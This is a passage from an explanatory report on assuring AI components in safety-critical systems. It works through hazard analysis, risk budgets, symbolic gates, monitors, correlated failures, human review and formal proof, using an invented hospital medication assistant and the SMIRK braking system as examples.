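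| Overconfidence | Errors made with high confidence | The model fills in a dose that the doctor left out | A maximum share of notes without a dose for which the model enters one |
| Unsupported output | Output contradicts its source | The draft contains a drug that the note doesn't mention | Reject any draft whose drug name is not in the note |
| Tool failure | More errors from connected tools | The records system returns no weight | Pass no draft without a recorded weight |

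Some of these requirements are absolute, and others set a maximum failure rate. Adelard points out that a learned component will fail any absolute requirement, because it won't respond accurately to every possible input. The absolute requirements therefore belong to symbolic components, such as the rule engine.

FMEA starts from a part that fails, so it can miss hazards that arise while every part works. To help find some of these, analysts in a hazard and operability study apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other" to each flow of information. Applying "more" to the patient's weight might make them think of pounds entered as kilograms, and applying "other" to the patient might make them think of a note filed in the wrong record.

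Another method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), grew out of Leveson's work on accidents. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), analysts use it to find unsafe interactions and inadequate control, whereas they use FMEA to find broken components. They name the losses they want to avoid, draw who controls what and what feedback they get, and then ask how each control action could be unsafe. The four possibilities are that nobody takes the action when it is needed, somebody takes it when it is harmful, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. For the action "approve an order", the pharmacist might leave an urgent antibiotic waiting, approve a normal dose for a patient with failing kidneys, approve before the laboratory result arrives, or let a repeat order run for a week too long. None of these errors requires a faulty component,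 and only the first would show up as a delay.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a software tool that itself uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards it found included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed before validation errors were resolved. Each hazard led to a safety constraint. This shows that STPA can find problems in the software around a model, but not how many it misses. The method's main drawback is the labour it requires. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method begin with a small trial, in which one or two people analyse a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough to do this in a few weeks. A hospital could start with a similar trial that analyses only wrong doses.

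The list of hazards also changes as the team responds to it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system: after adding one to an aircraft's electronics bay, engineers have to consider what happens if it fails. If the hospital blocks all orders without a recent kidney test, patients waiting for the test may get their medicine late. The team has to repeat the analysis until it finds no new hazards.

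### Setting and dividing a tolerable rate

Bloomfield and Rushby write that the acceptable frequency of a hazard depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They report that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle has been judged 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver. For the medication assistant, patients bear most of the risk while the hospital saves staff time, so the software team should not set the acceptable frequency alone.

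At 400 orders a day, or 146,000 a year, the hypothetical target of 1 in 10,000 lets the software pass 14.6 unsafe orders a year. If the pharmacist catches 90 percent of them, about 1.5 a year reach patients. Doctors and patients can more easily say whether they accept the target when it is stated this way.

Under a single rate, fifteen unsafe orders that each cause a day of nausea would count the same against the hospital's target as fifteen that include a fatal overdose. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. The hospital could also set a stricter limit for potentially fatal errors and report the worst cases separately.

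The next step is to divide the software's allowance between its parts, and it is safer to do this by type of error because the rule engine doesn't stop a fixed share of unsafe drafts. The rule engine must stop every dose above the limit for the recorded weight, and the model may make at most 1 unsafe error of any other kind per 10,000 drafts. A new model that makes fewer errors overall, but 3 per 10,000 of the kind the rule engine cannot detect, would then fail its own test before anyone connected it.

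The risk budget must also cover the other parts of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby note that mundane failures, such as a faulty update, use up some of it and leave less for the AI. If the hospital reserves 0.2 per 10,000 for notes filed under the wrong patient, 0.8 per 10,000 remains for the model.

### Will the pharmacist still catch 90 percent?

The reduction from 14.6 unsafe orders to 1.5 depends entirely on the pharmacist. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently, and an abbreviation that misleads the model could mislead the pharmacist too. The multiplication is correct only if the pharmacist catches 90 percent of the unsafe orders that have already passed the software. These orders are likely to be the most plausible ones, with a familiar drug and a dose below the limit.

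Pharmacists may also change how they work once they trust the software. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 US pharmacists to compare pictures of filled pill bottles with reference pictures. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with advice from an AI system and 100 without. Half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's verdict on features such as colour and shape, while the others also saw the AI's uncertainty.

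Without AI help, the pharmacists rejected 81.2 percent of wrongly filled bottles. When the AI correctly advised rejection, they rejected 91.8 percent with the plain verdict and 96.1 percent with the uncertainty display. When the AI wrongly approved the bottle, they rejected 76.7 and 83.3 percent, respectively. This last case applies to the medication assistant, because the software has in effect approved any order that reaches the pharmacist. At a catch rate of 76.7 percent, about 3.4 unsafe orders a year would reach patients instead of 1.5. To bring that number back to 1.5, the software would have to pass no more than about 1 unsafe order per 23,000.

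These percentages are weak evidence for any exact catch rate. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles that the AI wrongly approved, so each group made 30 such decisions, and the gap between 76.7 and 83.3 percent is only two decisions. Comparing pills also differs from reading a doctor's note, but the difference in how often errors occur probably matters more. Nearly a quarter of the bottles in the trial were wrong, and Lester and colleagues deliberately lowered the AI's accuracy from about 98 to 79 percent. If the medication assistant exactly met its target, an unsafe order would reach the pharmacists about once every 25 days. Staying alert for something that rare is much harder, so the real catch rate could well be lower than in the trial.

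*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that trust tends to rise when automation succeeds, fall faster when it fails, and settle with repeated use. In the paper's own experiment, 50 pharmacists learned after every AI-assisted decision whether they and the AI had been right. A hospital pharmacist who misses a wrong draft usually isn't told, and may count it as another success for the software. However, the experiment measured trust, and high trust doesn't always mean careless checking.

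The hospital should therefore treat the 90 percent as a separate requirement. It could require that pharmacists catch at least 90 percent of the unsafe drafts that pass the rule engine, both at the start and after three months of use. Validation sessions with planted errors can test the initial rate, and the hospital would have to repeat them after three months to test the later one.

### Operating conditions and data

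A rate means little unless the team states the conditions under which it applies. The medication assistant's operating conditions might include adult patients on six named wards, notes in English, an approved list of drugs, and weights recorded in kilograms. The requirements should also specify what happens to orders outside these conditions, for example that a pharmacist writes them by hand. Adelard suggests that a team may need to choose narrower conditions that a monitor can check. A monitor can easily check from the record that a patient is over 18, but checking that a note is clear would require another learned component, which could also be wrong.

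The data must then cover those conditions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an approach that begins with a catalogue of scenarios. For each scenario and learned component, designers specify how much training data they need and how it must vary. They can train on increasing amounts of data, plot the accuracy and estimate how much more data they would need to reach a target. The target balances the cost of data against the errors that remain and the cost of handling them elsewhere in the system. A hospital that buys a model instead of training one can still use such a catalogue to plan its tests.

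Adelard recommends justifying data by its relevance, integrity, sufficiency and completeness. These criteria can conflict. A data set that matches daily use contains few rare emergencies, so a team may deliberately add more, but it must then correct for them when calculating an error rate. Suppose rarely used drugs make up 1 percent of orders, and the software passes 20 unsafe orders per 10,000 for them and 0.5 per 10,000 for all others. In normal use, the overall rate would be about 0.7 per 10,000, which meets the target. If half of the test notes concerned rare drugs, the uncorrected rate would be about 10 per 10,000, and the software would appear to miss the target badly.

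Under the corrected figure, patients on rare drugs would face 20 times the target rate, and an overall target allows good results on common cases to hide this. The National Academies suggest setting a separate accuracy level for each scenario, with lower error rates where errors would do more harm. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. This would catch one team's oversight, but two teams of pharmacists with similar training could both overlook failing kidneys.

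### SMIRK, a braking system with a published safety case

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, is an example of the whole process applied to real software. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built it in a Swedish research project, described it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and published its code, data and safety case. They followed AMLAS, the six-stage method for assuring a learned component. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers say that nobody should use it in a real car.

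When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that don't resemble its training data, and a rule engine checks that the result is physically plausible. The car brakes if the first network detects a pedestrian and both checks pass.

A workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, though the driver could still brake. It could also brake for something harmless, known as ghost braking, which could also be fatal, and the driver could do nothing about it. The system requirement is therefore that SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into one requirement to recognise pedestrians and another to reject unfamiliar objects, then added numbers. The percentages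 on the right are for both networks tested together on images the developers had not used.

| Property | Requirement | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 metres | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 2.3% |
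| Error in a pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | 51.6 milliseconds per image at worst |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met every requirement, but the fourth row shows that it failed one. The written limit for such runs is 1 percent, but the test compared the result with a limit of 3 percent. The anomaly detector caused most of the missed detections, and without it the result was 0.13 percent. The detector reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and the share missed within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 percent. It made one hazard less likely and the other more likely, and no requirement specified an acceptable trade-off between them.

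The 93 percent target is also easier to test than to justify. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed that their system could reach it, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of deaths. The target also counts images, and a car's camera takes many images of each pedestrian. If the misses are scattered, the car may still brake for everyone, but if they all involve the same few people, it may never brake for them. The requirement about runs of five images partly addresses this problem, so the discrepancy over its limit matters more.

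The operating conditions were deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Twenty data requirements covered relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images had to show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, at every angle and at speeds up to 15 km/h, and the box marking a pedestrian could be at most 10 percent larger than necessary. After a formal inspection of the system requirements, two more were added, requiring the system to recognise pedestrians of any size and any appearance.

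The simulator generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and spheres. The team used different pedestrian figures for training and for each round of testing, and engineers from a separate company ran the final tests. But the simulator offered only eight pedestrian figures, and these included no girls or female road workers.

To test the whole system, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios that together include every pair of settings. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed when it hit them. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. Both count as passes because the requirement was to start braking. In another 13 scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK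 never braked.

The simulation leaves much unproved. Apart from moving clouds, the scenes contained only scripted objects, so the network was exposed to very few of the harmless things found on a real road. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and so did all the shapes. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. The network also missed more pedestrians when they were partly outside the camera's view.

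Since then, ISO has published the two car safety standards that were in development when the team wrote its paper, ISO 21448 in 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. Researchers have also extended AMLAS to reinforcement learning. These give later teams more guidance, but they don't supply the missing road data. In March 2026, Adelard wrote that it would be challenging to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, because even detailed simulations simplify reality and nobody understands well how small differences in data affect a model.

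### Requirements that resist measurement

SMIRK's false detections also show the risk of measuring a substitute for what a team cares about. The test scored each box the network drew by dividing the area it shared with the true box around the pedestrian by the total area the two boxes covered. A score below 0.5 counted as a false detection. A real pedestrian in a box drawn too small could therefore count as an error, even though braking would have been right. After the anomaly detector had rejected all the simple shapes, most of the remaining false detections were distant children with badly fitting boxes. The 0.015 percent therefore mostly measures how well the boxes fit and is a poor measure of ghost braking. Borg and colleagues noticed this and used separate terms for false detections and ghost braking, but a reader who saw only the table could easily confuse them.

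Requirements that use words like "helpful" and "clinically appropriate" are harder to test, because there is no single correct answer to compare the output with. Adelard notes that AI often gets tasks whose requirements are subjective or that have several good solutions, as when two antibiotics may both suit a patient. A hospital could measure how often the draft matches the order that a doctor signed in the past, but this would penalise a better choice and reward copying an old mistake. It could count the drafts that pharmacists approve unchanged, but this would be worse than having no measure, because the count would also rise if pharmacists stopped reading the drafts.

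Asking two pharmacists to judge each draft is better, but their disagreement limits what the hospital can measure. If they disagree on the appropriateness of 1 order in 100, they will dispute 100 orders in every 10,000, far more than the 1 unsafe order that the target allows. The target works only with a narrower definition of "unsafe", such as the wrong patient, the wrong drug or a dose outside a range the pharmacists agreed on in advance. The hospital can still ask pharmacists to rate a sample of drafts for appropriateness and explain their objections in writing. Those ratings can't confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000, but the objections may reveal a hazard that the definition left out.

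## Design that limits the harm of a component's failure

Once a team has listed the errors the system must not make, designers decide which part will stop each one. No test can show that a language model will never misread a dose, so safety work in the design phase is mostly about architecture, meaning which parts the system has, what each part is allowed to do and how they connect. A weak component can be acceptable if other parts limit the harm when it fails.

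*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes two approaches. Engineers can try to make the AI component itself trustworthy, or they can place little trust in it and guard it with simpler parts that they understand almost completely. Most real designs fall between the two.

Adelard lists three arguments for accepting an AI component that will sometimes fail: its failures cause no hazard, other parts or people prevent the hazard, or the AI removes a greater risk than it adds. One system may need all three. In the invented medication assistant, a misspelt ward name might be harmless, and the rule engine blocks doses above the weight-based limit. The hospital relies on the pharmacist to catch wrong doses below that limit, and might also argue that the drafts prevent more errors than they cause. To support that last argument, it would need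 error figures from before the assistant was introduced.

### A learned component behind a symbolic gate

A gate is a rule-based part that every output must pass before it has any effect. The medication assistant's gate could work like this:

1. The language model fills in a form with the drug, dose, unit and frequency. It has no other way to affect an order.
2. The gate rejects forms with missing fields, unknown drugs or unknown units.
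3. The gate fetches the patient's weight from the hospital's records and compares the dose with the limit.
4. The gate either passes the draft to the pharmacist or blocks it and gives a reason.

The restriction in step 1 is essential because a model that could also message nurses directly could send a wrong dose around the gate. Engineers may be able to prove that the gate follows its rules, but the gate also needs correct information. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian. A guard that checks the car's plans against the same list of detected objects won't protect the pedestrian either. For the same reason, the gate fetches the patient's weight itself. If the language model supplied it, one misreading could corrupt both the dose and the limit used to check it.

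Schuler's *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components* proposes a "seam contract" that specifies what a symbolic part may assume about a learned part's output. The contract defines the permitted data and the current rules, and comes with a monitor and a log of decisions. The hospital's contract might require a dose in milligrams, the name of the model version and a fallback if either is missing. The paper is a dissertation plan, so there is no evidence yet that these contracts catch more errors than ordinary checks.

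There is some evidence that symbolic checks improve results. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which learned components propose engineering actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. If an action breaks a rule, the engine can block it, lower its priority, switch to a fallback or alert a person.

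The paper reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time. The system generated computational grids for 312 aircraft surfaces, and the researchers measured how well the grids captured the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the surface. The full system scored 98 percent. Removing the symbolic constraints lowered the score to 85 percent, and removing either of two learned parts lowered it more, by 23 and 18 points. The constraints therefore improved the grids, but the experiment used an older version of the grid generator and didn't measure how many dangerous actions the constraints would stop.

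HAIMEDA, which Sigloch and Benzmüller built to help an expert write damage reports on medical devices, is closer to the medication assistant (*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, 2026). Logical rules check the inputs before a language model writes anything, and further checks compare the text with its sources. The researchers added invented content to some texts, removed important information from others, and ran each check 100 times.

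| What the system checks | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity of meaning | 72% | 65% |

The 100 percent covers only the inputs that somebody had listed as required. The 83 percent falls short of 100 because the program has to find the dates in ordinary prose before it can do the simple work of comparing them, and its patterns don't cover every way of writing dates.

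A similar check could catch some misread doses that stay below the weight limit, such as 50 milligrams instead of 5. The gate could reject any draft whose dose doesn't appear in the note. If the model made 5 such errors per 10,000 drafts and the check caught 83 percent, 0.85 per 10,000 would remain. That would meet the target of 1 but leave only 0.15 for all other errors. The hospital would have to measure the catch rate on its own notes and count false alarms, which HAIMEDA's table of results doesn't include.

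### Monitors and a trusted fallback

A gate is one kind of runtime monitor. Adelard describes three kinds, according to what they watch. The examples are invented.

| Monitor | What it watches | In the medication assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Inputs and surroundings | Is the patient an adult on an approved ward? | Some conditions are hard to check automatically |
| Health | The AI component's internal state | Is the model's confidence in the drug name low? | It usually depends on the component it is monitoring |
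| Behaviour | Outputs | Is the dose above the limit? | Nobody can list every wrong output |

Adelard warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. If the model reports 99 percent confidence in a drug name, the hospital can't conclude that the model is wrong once in 100 orders.

A monitor also needs a response to trigger. In the Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor and colleagues apply throughout GURU, a complex component runs the system while conditions are safe. A decision module monitors those conditions and hands control to a simpler, verified component before they become unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled aircraft that must stay within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over. If the aircraft flies at 20 metres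 per second and the fallback needs 5 seconds to turn it around, the fallback must take over at least 100 metres before the boundary.

Most AI systems have no such simple substitute because, as Adelard points out, engineers would probably have used conventional software in the first place if it could do the task. The fallback is usually a person. In the hospital, the pharmacist can write a few orders by hand when the model fails, but 400 at once would delay urgent medicines. The design needs enough staff for an outage and a way to put urgent orders first.

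Adelard defines three regions to decide when monitors should step in. The safe region contains the conditions in which the system stays safe. The effective region contains the conditions in which specifications and tests indicate that it works. The operational envelope covers normal use and should lie inside both. If the medication assistant refused every note in French, it might be safe on those notes but not effective. It might be effective but not safe for patients with failing kidneys, so the operational envelope should exclude them until the hospital adds a kidney check.

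In practice, the region where a learned component is effective does not have clean boundaries. The component can work on two similar notes and fail on a third, so Adelard cautions that good performance is not guaranteed even inside that region.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection identifies individual inputs that are unlike the training data. For the medication assistant, such an input might be a note about a newly approved drug. Drift, by contrast, is a change across many inputs over time.

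*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys out-of-distribution detection methods and divides them into filters and wrappers. A filter uses the model's own features, such as its confidence, while a wrapper is a separate algorithm around the model. Filters are more efficient, but their performance depends on the model. Wrappers are more independent, although engineers often have to build them for a particular model.

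The survey describes how a traffic-sign detector can fail. A car made for Europe could encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating conditions, or a rare European sign, which is inside them but may hardly appear in the training data. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers trained it. A monitor that only compares inputs with the training data has no basis for flagging a sign that appears there often, even if the model gets it wrong.

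Hodge and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs will be a vital part of safe autonomous systems, but that current methods cannot yet guarantee safety. Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones are especially hard to detect. The field has no standard metrics and lacks suitable benchmarks outside image analysis. They also criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" as meaning "unsafe". A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may still work well under black ones, while a note with "mg" where the doctor meant "mcg" looks ordinary but gives a dose a thousand times too high.

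Adelard is more sceptical of using monitors to detect these inputs, because all the methods assume that the training data has the same distribution as the data in use, and some may reduce the model's accuracy. It advises against relying heavily on such monitors, and recommends making the AI itself more robust and studying the consequences of a missed detection. A hospital that buys its model can compare new notes only with the ones it used for testing.

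False alarms can make even a fairly accurate detector hard to use. Suppose 1 percent of the 400 daily orders are truly unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the others. Each day it would raise about 4 correct alarms and 20 false ones, and it would miss an unfamiliar order every two or three days. Pharmacists might soon start ignoring it. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in the requirements. Both rates matter because a detector that reduces one kind of error can introduce another. The anomaly detector in the SMIRK braking system, for example, removed most false detections but also rejected real pedestrians. A hospital could still use a detector to send some notes to the pharmacist, as long as its safety argument doesn't depend on the detector catching every unfamiliar order.

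### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy means having more than one part do the same job, so that one can fail without causing harm. Suppose that two programs read each patient's weight from a scanned form, and the assistant passes an order only if they agree. Each program misreads the weight in 0.2 percent of orders. If their failures are independent, both fail in

0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004,

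or 4 per million orders. At 400 orders a day, that is about one every 20 months.

Now suppose that 10 percent of each program's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a smudge that makes a 6 look like an 8. These shared failures alone occur in

0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002,

or 2 per 10,000 orders. Other coincidences add very little. Both programs now fail together about 30 times a year, roughly 50 times as often as under independence. A shared cause is also likely to produce the same wrong number, so comparing the two readings won't reveal it. Not every misread weight leads to an unsafe order, but if they all did, this one type of error would use up the assistant's target of 1 in 10,000 twice over.

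Adding more programs would not fix this if the smudge misled all of them. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the same limit for groups of AI agents. In its model of shared failures, adding agents can't reduce the group's failure rate below the correlation between agents times one agent's failure rate. With the figures above, the shared portion would have to fall from 10 to 5 percent to reduce joint failures to 1 per 10,000.

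Ten percent may well be optimistic for copies of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that require rough numerical estimates. On the main data set, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. These figures describe the size and direction of numerical errors, so they can't directly replace the 10 percent in the calculation. But they suggest that running one model twice gives little independent checking.

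Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine models from seven families that voted on how sentences relate in meaning. The panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and its accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independence would predict. According to the formula in *Odds Law* (2026), *n* voters with correlation *γ* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent ones. At a correlation of about 0.39, nine voters are worth 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

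Programs written by AI also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, which limits the benefit of redundancy. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model.

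*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found 429 coincident failures among 48 programs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. This confirms the result of a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with programs written by people. Many of the faults came from a few weaknesses in the specification, which using different models can't fix. Voting among the programs still reduced the average number of failures significantly, so redundancy was useful even though the failures weren't independent.

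Combining redundant parts can also introduce new faults. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or another object, so it never correctly predicted her path.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to validate that components fail independently, partly because some situations are hard for every component. The hospital therefore shouldn't rely on the figure of 4 per million. It would do better to compare sources that are less likely to be wrong for the same reason, such as the scanned form and the patient's weight at an earlier visit. If the weight is 132 on the form and 60 kilograms in the earlier record, a nurse can check whether somebody entered pounds on the form.

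### Abstention and human approval

Redundancy is often more useful if the system gives no answer and passes the case on when its components disagree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested groups of five models. With majority voting, they gave about 14 or 15 wrong answers per 100 questions. When at least four models had to agree, they gave about 5, but also answered fewer questions. The figures come from different numbers of benchmarks (seven and ten), so the size of the improvement is approximate.

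Agreement between repeated answers from one model is weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong answers can agree as strongly as right ones. In the paper, agreement scored from 0.61 to 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hospital could use low agreement as a reason to abstain, but it shouldn't treat high agreement as proof that a draft is right.

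Asking several models about every order is also expensive. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a test on medical questions, polling twelve models cost 10.2 times as much as using the best one and was 0.3 percentage points less accurate. The best group of four gained 1.1 points at 3.1 times the cost, but the researchers could identify that group only after seeing the results. They suggest consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. This saves money but misses errors the first model makes confidently.

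The pharmacist writes the order if the assistant abstains, and otherwise must approve the assistant's draft. Adelard calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop", because a person mediates all or the most important decisions. With a human "on the loop", the AI acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human "in command", the AI acts only on request and on specified tasks. Adelard considers human-in-the-loop the most realistic choice for nuclear sites, but notes that it may not suit systems that make rapid decisions or process large volumes of data.

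Volume could be a problem in the hospital too, because one pharmacist reviewing all 400 orders in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each, without breaks. In the trial of HAIMEDA, writing time fell by half and research time by a third, but final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30 percent. The trial compared only three reports written with the system and three without, all by one expert, and didn't assess whether the expert accepted the software's output too readily. Even so, the hospital shouldn't assume that reviewing a draft will take less time than reviewing a doctor's own order.

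The screen design also affects whether approval works as a separate check. A pharmacist who sees only the draft has nothing to compare it with, like a guard that relies on a faulty list of objects. The screen should show the doctor's note beside the draft and highlight where the dose came from. This makes a change from 5 to 50 milligrams easier to spot, but it won't help if the doctor wrote a wrong but plausible dose.

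### Do tight bounds remove the benefit of AI?

Adelard acknowledges that limits on an AI component make it easier to monitor but remove some of the benefit of using it. AI is valuable partly because it can handle inputs that nobody has tested, so allowing only tested inputs would severely restrict it. Bounds alone don't justify using AI because, as Adelard remarks, a random number generator could also produce outputs within a safe range. Bloomfield and Rushby add that simple guards can intervene crudely, for example by making a car brake hard for a cardboard box.

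One way to limit harm is to let the AI propose almost anything but check each proposal before using it. This works well when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Adelard's examples include testing a design in a model and trying out a plan on a digital copy of the system. The AI can fail often and still be useful, because one good design is enough. GURU's similar workflow completed usable simulations for 74 of 100 unfamiliar aircraft shapes, up from less than 1 percent before, so its strict checks did not remove the benefit.

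Another solution is to add gentler interventions before the drastic one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants in which one system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a highly assured shutdown system is the last resort. The limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns less frequent. The hospital could ask the pharmacist to confirm unusual doses and block only doses above the limit.

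These solutions help the medication assistant less than they help GURU, because the hospital cannot use a simulator to check whether a patient needs a particular drug. The hospital therefore has to exclude some orders altogether. If the assistant's operating conditions excluded 30 percent of orders, staff would write 120 a day by hand and the assistant would draft the other 280. If all orders took equally long to write, the hospital would lose about 30 percent of the time the assistant saves. It would lose more if most of the excluded orders were for rare drugs that take longer to look up.

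## Verification of symbolic components by formal proof

The invented medication assistant relies heavily on its gate. Testers can run thousands of orders through the gate, but the next order may combine a drug, dose and weight they never tried. Because the gate follows explicit rules, a formal proof can cover every combination. Proofs about neural networks usually establish much narrower properties.

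### What a formal proof consists of

A formal proof about software has four ingredients:

- The specification states the property in precise logic.
- The program, or a simplified mathematical model of it, is the thing that should have the property.
- The assumptions state what the proof takes for granted, for example that the processor behaves as its manual describes.
- The checker is a program that accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones.

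Someone who relies on the result doesn't have to read the proof. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), they only have to trust the statement, the model of the environment and the checker. This matters because the proofs the paper discusses typically run to about 600,000 lines.

Engineers have three main ways to get a proof.

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
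| Model checking | A tool explores every state that a model can reach | There may be too many states to explore |
| Automated solving | A solver looks for values that break the property, or shows that none exist | The solver may run out of time or not support the logic needed |
| Interactive theorem proving | A person or an AI writes the proof, and the checker accepts or rejects it | Writing the proof can take a lot of work |

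Model checking suits behaviour that unfolds over time. For example, if the model allows a doctor to change a dose after the gate has approved the draft but before the pharmacist opens it, a model checker would find that sequence. Automated solving suits the dose rule. An engineer can have a solver search for an approved order whose dose is above the limit, and if the solver shows that there is none, the property holds. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that some solvers can produce a certificate for an independent checker to confirm. Interactive theorem provers, such as Lean and Rocq, can handle much richer properties.

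### Proving the dose rule

The property to prove is that, for every order, approval implies that the dose is at or below the limit for the recorded weight. Let *d* be the dose in milligrams, *w* the recorded weight in kilograms and *k* the drug's limit in milligrams per kilogram. The specification is then

approved → *d* ≤ *k* × *w*.

Suppose that a programmer wrote the rule like this:

1. If there is a recorded weight and *d* > *k* × *w*, reject the order.
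2. Otherwise, approve it.

To prove the property, an engineer has to consider every way the program can approve an order. If a weight is recorded, approval means that *d* is at most *k* × *w*, as required. If no weight is recorded, the proof fails, because *w* has no value and the program approves any dose. A solver would report a counterexample, such as 5,000 milligrams for a patient with no recorded weight.

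Another program might store a missing weight as zero. The limit would then be zero, and the rule would reject every positive dose. But if the dose is also missing and stored as zero, the condition 0 > 0 is false and the gate approves an empty order. Pharmacists would also be warned that ordinary doses were too high, when the real problem was the missing weight.

The repaired rule deals with the weight first:

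1. If there is no recorded weight above zero, reject the order and report the missing weight.
2. If *d* > *k* × *w*, reject the order.
3. Otherwise, approve it.

The specification also needs a repair, because "the limit for the recorded weight" is undefined for a patient with no recorded weight. In the new version, approval implies that a weight above zero is recorded and that *d* ≤ *k* × *w*. The proof has three cases.

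| Case | Gate's decision | Why the property holds |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded weight above zero | Reject | The property only restricts approved orders |
| Weight above zero, *d* > *k* × *w* | Reject | The property only restricts approved orders |
| Weight above zero, *d* ≤ *k* × *w* | Approve | Both required conditions are true |

Every order falls into exactly one of these cases, so the property holds for all orders. For a 60-kilogram patient and a drug with a limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram, the gate will never approve more than 600 milligrams.

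A gate that rejected everything would also satisfy this property. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore argues that a specification should include what a system must be able to do as well as what it may do. Here, the gate must also approve every complete order with a recorded weight above zero and a dose at or below the limit. The repaired rule satisfies this requirement too.

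### What proofs and tests found in Cedar

Amazon Web Services combined proofs with testing when it built Cedar, a language for writing access policies. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action, such as reading a file. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

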